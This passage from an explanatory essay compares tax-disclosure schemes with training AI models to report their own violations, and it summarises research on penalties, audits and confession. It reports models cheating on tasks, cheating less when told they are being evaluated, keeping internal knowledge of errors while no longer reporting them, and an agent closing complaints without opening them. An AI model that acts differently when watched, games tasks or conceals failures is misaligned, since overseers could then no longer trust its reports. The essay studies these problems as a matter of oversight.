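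They tried it on programming problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. Wrong attempts fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent of all answers, while three methods with fixed rewards ended near 60 percent. On a separate set of 400 problems, the model trained this way made wrong attempts 57 percent of the time, against 84 percent for one of the fixed methods, but it declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems overall. When the researchers trained a solver alone and rewarded it for declining, it declined almost every problem. Each figure comes from a single training run. The solver could decline but not confess, so the experiment tests penalties and audits but not an exemption for disclosure.

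### What taxpayers know and models may not

A taxpayer can read about the penalty before deciding what to do. In training, the score comes after the model's attempt and changes its later behavior. Once the model is in use there may be no penalty, so the developer needs training to produce disclosure that continues without one.

Some models now appear to distinguish the two situations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it into cheating, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed. The test was quick, and peralice calls it tentative, but a model that responds this way resembles a company that discloses only when it expects an audit. Apollo Research, which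 studies deception in AI models, has found models reasoning more about how people grade or oversee them, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in what they write.

A model may also fail to disclose a violation because it didn't recognize one. Feng and colleagues could not tell whether their silent models had missed the error or had recognized it and did not report it. Bottman and Oblomkov had better evidence from one of their logic tasks, where they examined the internal activity of ten models that had stopped giving honest answers. A simple classifier could still separate the true cases from the false ones with high accuracy, so those models had kept the information but stopped reporting it. A penalty for silence treats both kinds of model alike, and a model that can't recognize its violations might learn to report a violation every time.

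The Canadian form avoids part of this problem because a taxpayer only has to describe the transaction, not decide whether it was abusive. In the same way, an agent could report that it closed 40 complaints without opening them, and the shop owner could check this against the records. The agent would not have to judge whether it had broken a specification that even graders interpret differently.

Information about a failure may not be enough to make a model report it, however. When Feng and colleagues told a model that its answer was wrong, its admissions did not become more consistent. Supplying the first few words of a report had a larger effect. Taxpayers choose whether to file the optional form, but a developer can make an agent complete a report after every task, even when it has nothing to admit.
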